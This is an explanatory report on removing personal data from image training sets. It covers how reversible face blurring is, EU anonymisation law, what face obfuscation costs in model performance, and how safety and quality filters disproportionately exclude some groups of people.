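Adding noise to the pixelised blocks puts an upper limit on D, and the limit falls as the noise increases. Pixelisation alone guarantees less. For example, an all-black picture and an all-white one are as easy to tell apart after pixelisation as before.

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested the blurs in two widely used image libraries, including the rounding that makes them harder to reverse. The table shows the percentage of characters that text-recognition software read correctly in 400 pictures of number plates, and the percentage of digits it read correctly in Google Street View house numbers.

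| Method | Plates, before reversal | Plates, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 35 | 88 | 56.8 | 84.2 |
| Heavier blur | 26 | 60 | 29.6 | 55.4 |
| Pixelisation, 4 × 4 blocks | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Pixelisation, 2 × 2 blocks | 23 | 23 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Pixelisation, one block | 22 | 22 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

The plate reader's 22 per cent is probably guesswork, since a single block shows only the plate's average colour. Pixelisation into 4 × 4 blocks revealed hardly more than that. The most relevant figure for CommonPool is the 84.2 per cent for house numbers under the lighter blur, because CommonPool's script used the same setting.

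The test favours the attacker, who knows the exact blur settings and which part of the picture is blurred. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose this setup to measure the worst case. The setup is fairly realistic for CommonPool, because its script and face positions are public.

They also measured success only on digits and plates, because trying to recognise real people would have raised ethical problems. These percentages can't be applied to faces. A digit has ten possible values, and software can read it correctly from a poor reconstruction, but a reconstructed face has to be good enough to distinguish one person from many similar-looking ones.

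*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argues that a strong blur effectively removes the fine detail in a face, and that sharpening software only invents a plausible one. It adds that Google Street View had blurred faces since 2009 without any major incident of someone reversing the blur. The newer results partly support the paper's argument, since reversal worked much less well on the heavier blur, but they also show that a common setting was too weak, at least for digits.

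An attacker may be able to identify someone from an obscured face without restoring it. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on faces blurred with YouTube's tool. The networks could pick the right person from a set of 40 more than half the time, compared with one time in 40 by guessing. *Fantômas* (2022) points out that software built to repair photographs can also make obscured faces easier to recognise, because blur, pixelisation and noise resemble ordinary photo damage.

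Mahloujifar and colleagues ran a similar recognition test on house numbers, training the software on obscured digits labelled with the correct answers. It identified 84 per cent of digits under the lighter blur and 55 per cent when they were pixelised into 4 × 4 blocks, but only 24 per cent with 2 × 2 blocks and 20 per cent with a single block. Even when pixelisation cannot be reversed, software may therefore still identify what it hides if the blocks are too small and there are few possible answers.

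This kind of attack needs a list of candidates and examples of each, so it is unsuitable for finding a stranger among billions of people. It would be more of a threat to the wedding guest, because an attacker with the guest list and a clear picture of everyone on it would have perhaps a hundred candidates.

### Identifying someone without the face

None of these tests check whether a person can be identified from the rest of the image. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is hidden but who can still be identified by their team and shirt number.

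In CommonPool, the caption is often enough to identify a person whose face has been blurred. Hong and colleagues found blurred pictures whose captions still named the person and the event. The dataset also links to the unblurred originals, most of which were still online in 2025, so a user can usually see the face without reversing the blur.

Deleting the captions and links would help, but an image search might still find the original, because everything outside the face is unchanged. It might also find another picture from the same event. If a guest was the only person there in a yellow suit, a friend's tagged photo of them in it would reveal their name. Hair, posture, build, badges and other text can also identify people.

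CommonPool's curators saw a hint of this when models they trained on the blurred pictures could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. They suggested that the models were using clues from outside the face, or that the blurring had missed some faces. The audit has since confirmed that the blurring missed faces, but the models may also have used other clues.

Current AI models are also good at working out where a picture was taken. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could place 40.2 per cent of their test photographs within half a kilometre of the true location. Their tool finds the clues in each picture, edits those the user wants to hide, and checks what a model can still infer. Using it reduced the share to 14.6 per cent.

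One photograph in seven still revealed its location after editing that targeted the clues, though the test photographs may be easier to place than a typical picture from the web. Knowing the block where someone lives or works doesn't identify them by itself, but it narrows the search considerably. The tool is meant for people about to share their own pictures. Jin and colleagues made more than 20,000 calls to AI models to evaluate it on 1,454 images, so a similar process would be very expensive for billions of them.

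### Is a blurred photograph legally anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous photographs, so developers have a strong interest in whether blurring is enough to make a photograph anonymous. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025, though it concerned written comments rather than pictures.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors for their views on compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to tell who had written them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the respondents about this.

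According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. Comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected and shared with Deloitte could be personal data for the SRB but anonymous for Deloitte. The SRB still had to tell people about sharing their comments with Deloitte, because that duty depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected them.

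Under the full judgment, available on the legal research site Lexploria, the recipient's copy counts as anonymous only if the recipient can neither undo the protection nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other data. Any remaining risk of identification must be insignificant, for example because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time and money. If the recipient could pass the data to someone able to identify the people in it, the data counts as personal for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with it.

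The unblurred original of a photograph has much the same role as the SRB's information about who wrote which comment. CommonPool gives every user a link to the original, so a user would find it very hard to argue that the blurred picture is anonymous. A company that sells blurred pictures without captions, links or location data has a better argument, as long as buyers can't find the originals through an image search.

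The EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), applies the ruling to the GDPR. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both. That combination identifies the person even if their face is blurred.

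Under the draft, data is anonymous if it passes three tests: it contains no unique combination of details about one person, nobody can link it to other data about that person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about them from it. The wedding picture would probably fail all three, given the guest's clothes, the other photographs of the event and the clues to its location. Even then, the developer can still show that the picture is anonymous by showing that nobody with access is reasonably likely to identify the guest.

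Whether someone can be recognised then depends largely on who has access to the data. The EDPB lists friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who might recognise someone. It also describes a research institute that can disregard such people because its table of medical data is well protected and unlikely to reach them. A developer with a secure private collection could make the same argument, but the curator of a public dataset could not.

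Developers can't rely on nobody wanting to identify the people in blurred pictures, since the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cautions against counting a lack of motivation. A contract that forbids identification helps, but does not have the force of a legal ban. Sending blurred pictures to a contractor for labelling doesn't make them anonymous if the developer keeps the originals. The contractor works on the developer's behalf, so if the developer can identify people, the pictures are personal data for both.

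The draft is strictest about whole datasets. It treats a set as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and a method of identification can count as successful even if it works on just one person. CommonPool plainly fails this test. A set run through a detector with 99.9 per cent recall would also fail if anyone in the 2.4 million remaining pictures were identifiable.

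Even if most pictures in the set show nobody, the anonymisation draft treats the entire set as containing personal data unless the developer handles the personal and non-personal data separately. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another July draft, says that in a mixed set the GDPR applies to the processing of the personal data. To separate out the pictures with missed faces, the developer would first have to find them.

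These drafts do not bind courts. The European Commission used its own reading of the SRB ruling to propose a narrower definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities responded with "marked unease", according to the National Law Review. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council rejected the Commission's approach in February.

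Blurring can still help a developer legally. The EDPB lists anonymising or pseudonymising scraped data among the safeguards that can tip the legitimate interest test in the developer's favour. Hong and colleagues say a strong blur may also mean that a face no longer counts as biometric data, but they warn that regulators could treat incomplete blurring as evidence that a developer knew of the risk and did too little about it. The developer also shouldn't call the pictures "anonymous" if people in them are still identifiable.

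A picture that counts as anonymous today may not count as anonymous later. The EDPB expects AI agents to make it cheaper to gather scattered information and identify people from it. If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and whoever is using it must comply with the GDPR from then on. A curator could release a new version with the faces hidden more thoroughly, but anyone who had downloaded the old one would still have the less thoroughly blurred pictures.

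## What does removal cost in model performance?

Blurring the faces in a training set makes a model slightly worse at recognising objects and can make it much worse at tasks that involve people. On ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, accuracy usually falls by less than one percentage point. Models that locate people's joints in everyday photographs can lose more than ten points.

### Object recognition

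The claim that blurring faces does little harm to model performance comes mainly from *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022). Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), yet 17 per cent of the pictures show a face. The researchers found the faces with Amazon's Rekognition and paid online workers to correct the results. They then trained 15 neural networks, three times each, on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces, and on pictures with grey boxes over the faces.

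On average, the networks' first guess was right for 70.0 per cent of the original pictures, 69.4 per cent of the blurred ones and 69.1 per cent of those with grey boxes. No network lost more than one point with blurring, but four lost 1.1 or 1.2 points with the boxes, which is more than the one-point maximum given in the paper's summary.

In that comparison, the researchers altered the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures. Models in everyday use normally see clear faces, so testing on clear ones is more useful to a developer. When the researchers trained on blurred pictures and tested on the originals, performance fell by 0.9 points on average and 1.4 at most, which is still small.

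Losses were much bigger than average for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. The share of pictures for which the right answer was among the network's first five guesses fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Losses were also bigger in categories where the blur covered more of the picture, averaging 0.3 points where it covered less than 1 per cent and 4.0 points where it covered at least 8 per cent.

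Results for single categories can mislead, though. First-guess accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although few of those pictures show a human face. The two breeds look very alike, and the networks just chose "Siberian husky" over "Eskimo dog" more often. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers accepted a correct answer anywhere in the first five guesses.

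Many developers train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to another task with a smaller dataset. After this adaptation, networks first trained on blurred images were about as good at recognising scenes and finding people in photographs as those first trained on the originals.

### Captioned web pictures

CommonPool's curators tested blurring on image-text models of the CLIP type. They did this only at what they call medium scale, with a pool a hundredth the size of the full set, and filtered the pool in two different ways. Gadre and colleagues report these results:

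| Filter | ImageNet accuracy, clear faces | Blurred faces | Average of 38 tests, clear faces | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed similarity threshold, English only | 20.9% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| Best-matching 30 per cent of pairs | 28.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The curators call the difference small, which is fair for the averages, but the fall from 20.9 to 19.6 per cent means that the model got about 6 per cent fewer pictures right. Most of the 38 tests concern objects, animals, places or satellite images, so they would barely show whether a model had become worse at understanding people. The curators' software also missed many faces, so the comparison shows the effect of blurring only some of them.

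Mahloujifar and colleagues ran a much larger test at Meta. They trained an image-text model from scratch on 2.1 billion pairs, once for each way of hiding faces, and trained smaller networks for three other tasks. Segmentation means outlining each object in a picture, and dense pose estimation means matching a person's pixels to points on a model of the body. Higher scores in the table are better. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the last two show average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how many objects or people the model finds and how accurately it locates them.

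| Faces | ImageNet classifier | Image-text model, tested on ImageNet | Segmentation | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.85 | 64.83 | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98 | 64.35 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Pixelisation, one block | 75.36 | 64.83 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| Pixelisation with noise, 4 × 4 blocks | 75.33 | 64.67 | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black-out | 75.09 | 64.38 | 34.4 | 61.0 |

The paper concludes that blur is the most useful of the four methods and black-out the least. The pose results support this, but blur came last on both ImageNet tests, behind even black-out.

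Neither ranking is very secure, because the researchers report no repeated runs and most of the gaps are tiny. Their model trained on blurred faces was also 3.5 points better at recognising traffic signs than the one trained on clear faces. Blurring faces seems unlikely to have caused that difference, which suggests that chance can move a score by that much. Yang and colleagues, who repeated their runs, found that blurring faces usually reduced performance slightly less than covering them.

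For recognition models, accuracy is a poor reason to choose blur over pixelisation. Pixelising the whole face into a single block protects privacy better than blurring it, and in these tests it reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

### How much of the picture a face fills

Losses are much larger when people are the subject of the picture. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) hid people in two sets of street pictures, BDD100K and Cityscapes, and in COCO, a set of everyday photographs. They trained models to find people in the altered pictures and tested the models on the originals. Besides blurring, they tried replacing real faces or bodies with ones generated by DeepPrivacy2.

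The table gives average precision for finding people. The first two rows are scored on the outline of each person and the third on the box around each person, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Training set | People with a detected face | Original | Faces blurred | Faces replaced | Bodies blurred | Bodies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
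| Cityscapes | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| COCO | 64% | 55.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 17.8 | 24.0 |

Pedestrians in street pictures are usually far away or facing elsewhere, so blurring their faces changes very little, but people in COCO are often close to the camera and looking at it. The researchers also used COCO to score how well the models located 17 points on the body, such as the nose, elbows and knees. That score fell from 65.2 to 53.5 with blurred faces, to 52.0 with grey boxes, and to 60.6 with generated faces.

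This loss is far bigger than the 1.8 points that Meta's researchers found for dense pose with blurred faces. The two teams used different tasks, measures and face detectors, and five of the 17 keypoints are on the head, which may explain some of the gap. A developer whose model has to understand posture shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

Missing facial detail explains only part of the drop in performance, because the COCO models also became worse at finding the person as a whole. Hukkelås and Lindseth suggest that a model trained on blurred faces learns to treat the blur as a sign that a person is there, and ordinary pictures lack that sign.

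An experiment with face detectors supports this. In *Safe Fakes*, Klomp, van Rijn and colleagues altered every labelled face in a training set, except for very small ones in some cases, and tested the resulting detectors on clear faces. Average precision was 91.0 with the original training pictures, but below 20 when they blurred, pixelised or blacked out each face. The detectors had learned to find blurred boxes, and longer training made most of them worse. Blurring the entire picture, which leaves no patch marking the face, did much less damage. When faces generated by DeepPrivacy, an earlier version of DeepPrivacy2, replaced the originals, the score was 88.3.

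Replacing whole bodies is harder than replacing faces. Generated bodies often have visible flaws or don't match the lighting in the rest of the picture. In the Cityscapes test, using them still lowered the score by 14.7 points. Newer generators may do better. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that DeepPrivacy2's bodies made a people detector less precise, while bodies from its own method did not.

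If the model doesn't need to recognise people, a developer can hide them completely with little loss of performance. Hukkelås and Lindseth repeated the Cityscapes test without the "person" category and found that hiding whole bodies did not affect the detection of cars, buses, lorries, trains or motorcycles. Only the detection of bicycles, cyclists and other riders got worse, probably because these overlap with people in the pictures.

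### Searching for similar pictures

The same pattern holds for image search. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) studies a system that helps police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg check suspicious documents by finding similar ones from earlier cases. Data protection law requires the police to anonymise closed cases before storing them, so the paper examines whether a search still returns the same pictures after anonymisation.

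The scores measure agreement with the original search results, with 100 meaning no change. For a public set of celebrity portraits, the score was 73.2 with pixelised faces, 67.3 with blurred faces and 31.0 with masked faces. For the police documents, with all detected text, barcodes and faces removed, the scores were 65.7, 50.8 and 43.2 respectively. These changes are large, as expected when the hidden part is most of what distinguishes one picture from another.

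Performance also depended on how much was hidden. On a public set of scanned documents, the score was 85.4 when a quarter of the text areas were blurred and 50.5 when all of them were.

Retraining the model on anonymised pictures usually lowered agreement further. Chen and colleagues point out that their measure favours the original model, because they used its results as the standard. A different result from an anonymised search isn't necessarily worse. On a separate task, classifying the celebrities' gender from blurred portraits, a model trained on blurred faces was right 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 89.9 per cent for the original model.

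### The case for unblurred driving video

South Korea allows some companies to train on unblurred street video, partly because supporters argue that driving systems must learn from people's posture and small movements. That argument is weak for systems that only need to detect pedestrians. *R-LiViT* (2025), a third set of street pictures, from roadside cameras, trained three detectors on either original or anonymised pictures and tested them on originals. The score for detecting people changed by at most 0.6 points, from 31.9 to 31.3, which was within the variation between runs.

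Studies disagree on how much removal harms performance. According to Chen and colleagues' review of earlier work, a 2022 study by Zhou and others on Cityscapes found that blurring or cutting out faces and number plates made models significantly worse at labelling pedestrians, though not vehicles. Replacing the faces and plates with generated ones avoided most of the damage.

The argument is stronger for systems that predict what a pedestrian will do next. Someone about to step off the kerb may first look towards the car, and a blur can hide which way their head is turned. Buettner and colleagues used software to locate points on the body in their own street pictures, before and after hiding the faces. They scored how closely the two sets of results agreed, and got 54.1 out of 100 with blurred heads and 79.6 with generated heads turned at the same angle as the originals. On a public set of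 driving pictures, the scores were 39.9 and 68.3.

These figures don't show how much worse a driving system would become, because no model was trained on the altered pictures. Such a system might learn to read posture from the rest of the body. But the figures do suggest that a company asking to use clear faces should first try generated ones. A useful test would be to train the same system on clear, blurred and generated faces and compare how well each version predicts whether pedestrians will cross, but none of these studies did that.

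### Expressions and gaze

Some tasks, such as recognising a smile or estimating where someone is looking, require a visible face. If a developer blurs the face in a picture labelled "smiling", a model can learn little from the label because the smile is no longer visible. There is little direct evidence on how much accuracy models trained on blurred faces lose at these tasks, perhaps because few people would expect them to work.

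Yang and colleagues tested how well networks recognize attributes such as smiling and wearing glasses. They trained networks on ImageNet with either clear or obfuscated faces, then adapted them using 5,000 clear portraits. Overall, the networks first trained on obfuscated faces did about as well as those trained on clear ones, but results varied a lot between networks, and blurring seemed to harm some and help others. The large initial training set may therefore not need clear faces, though this experiment still used thousands of them in the second stage.

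A developer could therefore blur the large set and pay volunteers for the clear portraits.

Generated faces help less here than they do in finding people, because the new face may have a different expression. Some tools instead modify the real face and keep its expression, but Hukkelås and Lindseth warn that these tools can't guarantee that they remove the person's identity. Keeping more of the original face makes the picture more useful for such tasks, but it may also make the person easier to recognise.

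For other portrait tasks, developers can sometimes make up for the lost detail. *Rethinking Portrait Matting with Privacy Preserving* (2022) trained models to cut people out of their background. With a training method designed to compensate for blurred faces, one model had an error of 7.94 on ordinary pictures, almost the same as its 7.99 after training on clear faces. This result doesn't carry over to expressions, because they depend much more on the face than a person's outline does.

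### Image generators

A generator trained only on blurred faces will presumably draw blurred faces, which is an obvious problem for anyone who wants portraits. Blurring can also affect the rest of the picture. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) tested this with OASIS, a generator that turns a map of labelled regions ("person", "road" and so on) into a picture. It used two scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. The other score measures how well the pictures match the map, with 100 as the best possible result.

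| Training set | FID, clear faces | FID, blurred faces | Match, clear faces | Match, blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff (everyday photographs) | 17.0 | 18.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| ADE-20K (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 28.3 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 47.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |

Image quality again fell most for everyday photographs and least for street scenes. The FID figures probably understate the harm, because the researchers compared the blurred-face model's output with blurred pictures, so it wasn't penalized for producing a smudge instead of a face. They also took the clear-face results from OASIS's developers instead of training that version themselves, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. OASIS is also an older and much simpler kind of generator than those that create images from written prompts.

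Filtering out nudity may also make image generators worse at drawing people. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users quickly posted generated images of people with tangled limbs and misplaced heads, especially people lying down. Many blamed the removal of nudity from the training data, reasoning that a generator needs to see unclothed bodies to learn anatomy.

The model did produce malformed bodies, but it is unproven that the filter caused them. Stability AI did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the filter. Other possible causes include too little training, poor captions and changes made after the main training.

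There is better evidence for a related problem in an earlier version, Stable Diffusion 2.0. In December 2022, Stability AI said that its adult-content filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training set, which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. The company blamed the many harmless pictures the filter had removed by mistake, and it loosened the filter for version 2.1. This was the company's own diagnosis and not a controlled experiment.

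### Training sets without people

Some developers have gone further and removed every picture that shows a person. In 2021 Yuki Asano and colleagues at the University of Oxford released PASS, a set of about 1.4 million openly licensed pictures without people, as a replacement for ImageNet. It has no labels, so it suits methods in which a network first learns from the pictures alone and then adapts to a particular task. Asano and colleagues found that networks trained this way on PASS did about as well as those trained on ImageNet, even at estimating people's poses.

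Those networks were still trained on many pictures of people in the second stage, when they learned the pose task. PASS shows that a network can learn edges, textures and shapes without pictures of people, but a model that has to analyze such pictures still needs them in its training.

Around the same time, OpenAI removed people from training data for a different reason, to prevent misuse of GLIDE, an early model that generated pictures from written prompts. It worried that others might use the full model to make fake pictures of real people, for example, so it released only a smaller version, trained on data from which it had filtered out people, violent objects and some hate symbols. The released model was largely unable to draw people, as intended. Its pictures were also worse in general, but it had less than a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the full GLIDE,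 so the filtering can't account for the whole drop in quality.

Few companies would accept that limitation in a commercial image generator today, because users expect it to produce pictures of people. The limitation is still reasonable for models that sort parcels, inspect roads or identify plants.

### Current large models

None of these experiments measures how blurring affects the performance of the large models that people now use to discuss or generate photographs. The closest experiment used Meta's image-text model, which was trained on 2.1 billion pairs, comparable in size to a commercial set. But the model was small, and the tests covered only naming objects and traffic signs. Meta did not report how blurring faces affected Llama 3's image recognition.

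It is also unclear whether larger models would lose more or less performance. Chen and colleagues' review cites two studies in which larger models lost less when trained on anonymised pictures, but Hukkelås and Lindseth found the opposite on COCO. All of these models are much smaller than current ones, so neither result is a good basis for a prediction.

*Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, but it hid private details in the pictures that users submit, not in the training data. Answers about blurred pictures had an average similarity of 75 per cent to answers about the originals, and masking gave 74 per cent. A model trained on clear faces can use what it has already learned about people when it processes a blurred face, unlike a model trained only on blurred faces.

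Nearly all of this research concerns faces, so there is much less evidence about how model performance changes when developers delete names from captions, discard scanned documents or replace whole scenes. A model trained on few forms and identity cards might be worse at reading them, which would matter to a bank checking customers' passports but not to most users of image generators.

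## Whom do the filters exclude?

Average scores can hide large differences between groups of people. A filter that is right most of the time may still remove many more pictures of women than of men, leaving fewer pictures of women for a model to learn from.

### How an accurate filter changes the balance

Suppose a nudity filter checks 10,000 harmless pictures from each of two groups of people, A and B. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of the pictures of group A and 12 per cent of those of group B, perhaps because people in group B often wear clothes that show more skin.

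| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pictures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 200 | 1,200 |
| Kept | 9,800 | 8,800 |
| Share of what is kept | 52.7% | 47.3% |

The filter classifies 93 per cent of these pictures correctly, but group B now makes up less than half of the set. The shift is small with one filter and would grow with more. Three filters with the same error rates and independent errors would reduce group B's share to 42 per cent.

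A strict filter can reduce a group's share more than a lenient one with the same gap in pass rates. If groups A and B start at equal size, B's final share is its pass rate divided by the sum of both pass rates. When a filter keeps 30 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, the gap is again ten points, but B's share falls to 40 per cent. This matters for web-scale datasets because their quality filters often discard most of the data.

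### The filters for DALL·E 2

OpenAI described one such case in 2022, in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, it used classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures. It accepted many false alarms, reasoning that it could teach a model something new later but would struggle to remove something the model had already learned. By OpenAI's account, the filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, most of it harmless.

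To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier generator GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. Filtering also made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in the captions and "man" 6 per cent less frequent.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The classifiers may have been biased, like the filter in the example above. The original data may also have shown women in sexualised settings more often than men, in which case even a filter with equal error rates would remove more women.

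The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a set that had equal numbers of each. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining pictures, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability p that a picture came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one. OpenAI then weighted each picture by p / (1 − p), so a picture with p = 0.8 counted four times. It kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might just have learned the filter's rule.

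With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 per cent of their original values. That largely solved the problem OpenAI had measured, but word counts don't show which women remained in the data. Extra weight also can't bring back the variety of the deleted pictures. It only restores the original balance, which already favoured male CEOs.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its broad filters less strict and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

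### The quality filter in DataComp

The DataComp team got its best results with CLIP-based filters, which score how well a picture matches its caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), which preceded the privacy audit of CommonPool, examined whom such a filter removes. The researchers applied it to 12.8 million pairs, kept the best-matching 30 per cent, and compared pass rates across groups.

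CommonPool doesn't record who is in its pictures, so the researchers had to estimate this in several ways:

- They searched captions for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman".
- They ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 pictures and used its guesses of gender and age for the 11,000 with exactly one face.
- They compared CLIP's numbers for those faces with its numbers for portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender.
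- They identified the language of captions and the countries of websites.

Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed filtering much less often than captions with other identity words. Pictures that Rekognition labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1 per cent before filtering and 63.9 per cent afterwards. Counts from the comparison with portraits gave a smaller gap, which grew from about 26 to 39 per cent. Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for this pattern, in which a group already under-represented in the data loses a larger share of its pictures than other groups do.

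Among people over 20, pictures labelled male were more common and passed the filters more often, and pictures of older women had especially low pass rates. Among children and teenagers, pictures labelled female were more common and passed more often.

The pattern was less clear for race. About two thirds of the faces most resembled the portraits of White people, but faces grouped as Black passed most often and those grouped as Asian least often.

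English captions had the highest pass rate of any language, 48 per cent, as one would expect from a model trained on English. Pictures from non-Western websites passed less often than those from Western ones. The gap was smaller among pictures with English captions, but it did not always disappear.

These figures depend on guesses about people, and the guesses are less accurate for some groups. The figures also don't prove that the people shown affect CLIP's scores, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions. The training set loses the same pictures either way, but better captions would help only if captions are the problem.

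*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how CLIP and other scoring models score images of people, using sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. CLIP generally ranked the pictures of Black people last, although the faces grouped as Black had passed most often in CommonPool. Both results can be right, because real captions and websites also affect the score. A developer therefore can't rely on a laboratory test alone to predict what a filter will do to a web-scale dataset.

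### Other filters, and the models trained afterwards

Some filters favour pictures of women. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that captions mentioning women were over-represented among the roughly 625,000 top-scoring pictures, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Of the top-scoring pictures' captions, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", 20 contained "lesbian" and none contained "non-binary". The predictor was trained on ratings by members of an English-language photography site and a few hundred AI enthusiasts, so it probably reflects their taste.

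A skewed training set doesn't always produce a worse model, so the models are worth testing too. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models on three sets of five billion pairs: one selected by CLIP, one selected by another classifier, and a random sample of English pairs. The model trained on CLIP's selection did best on standard tests such as ImageNet. But on other tests, particularly those with household objects and landmarks from around the world, both filtered sets gave worse results than the random sample.

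This is good evidence that quality filters can harm models' knowledge of less-represented places. It doesn't show what privacy filters do, because Wang and colleagues had removed harmful images and personal information from all three sets. Their models were still gender-biased when trained without quality filters, matching a random ImageNet picture with "male" rather than "female" about 85 per cent of the time.

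Safety filters can affect people they don't target. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed pictures of children from two datasets and trained image generators on the rest. A standard measure of image quality barely changed in most tests. But when the researchers asked for "mother", the women looked older than without the filtering, presumably because many pictures of young mothers also show their children.

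On one dataset, the model also became worse at drawing playgrounds. That dataset contained only pictures with a detected face, so removing pictures of children probably removed most of its playgrounds. A filter with fewer false alarms stopped the model from making mothers look older on this dataset but made playgrounds rarer on the other. Creţu and colleagues generated only 50 pictures per prompt for each model, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Still, a more precise filter isn't a complete solution, because correctly removing a picture of a child also removes everything else in it.

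Face blurring keeps pictures in the dataset, so a group whose faces the detector often misses loses privacy rather than representation. The audit of CommonPool found weak evidence of this for younger and darker-skinned people.

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests filtering some groups less strictly as a possible remedy. But to do this, a curator must first know which group each picture belongs to.

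### Why fairness tests need sensitive data

A filter can remove too many pictures of wheelchair users without anyone recording who uses a wheelchair. To find out whether it does, the developer has to label those people, and the label is special category data.

Software could guess the labels, as it did in the DataComp study, but the rules on such data apply even to wrong guesses. A dataset made with consent, such as Sony's FHIBE, can show how often a filter wrongly flags people from different groups, but not how many people from each group the filter removed from a scraped set, because the two sets contain different pictures.

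As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act let companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or have them developed, use special category data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Image generators normally aren't high-risk, so their developers usually could not rely on this permission.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

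Anyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example through pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
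6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

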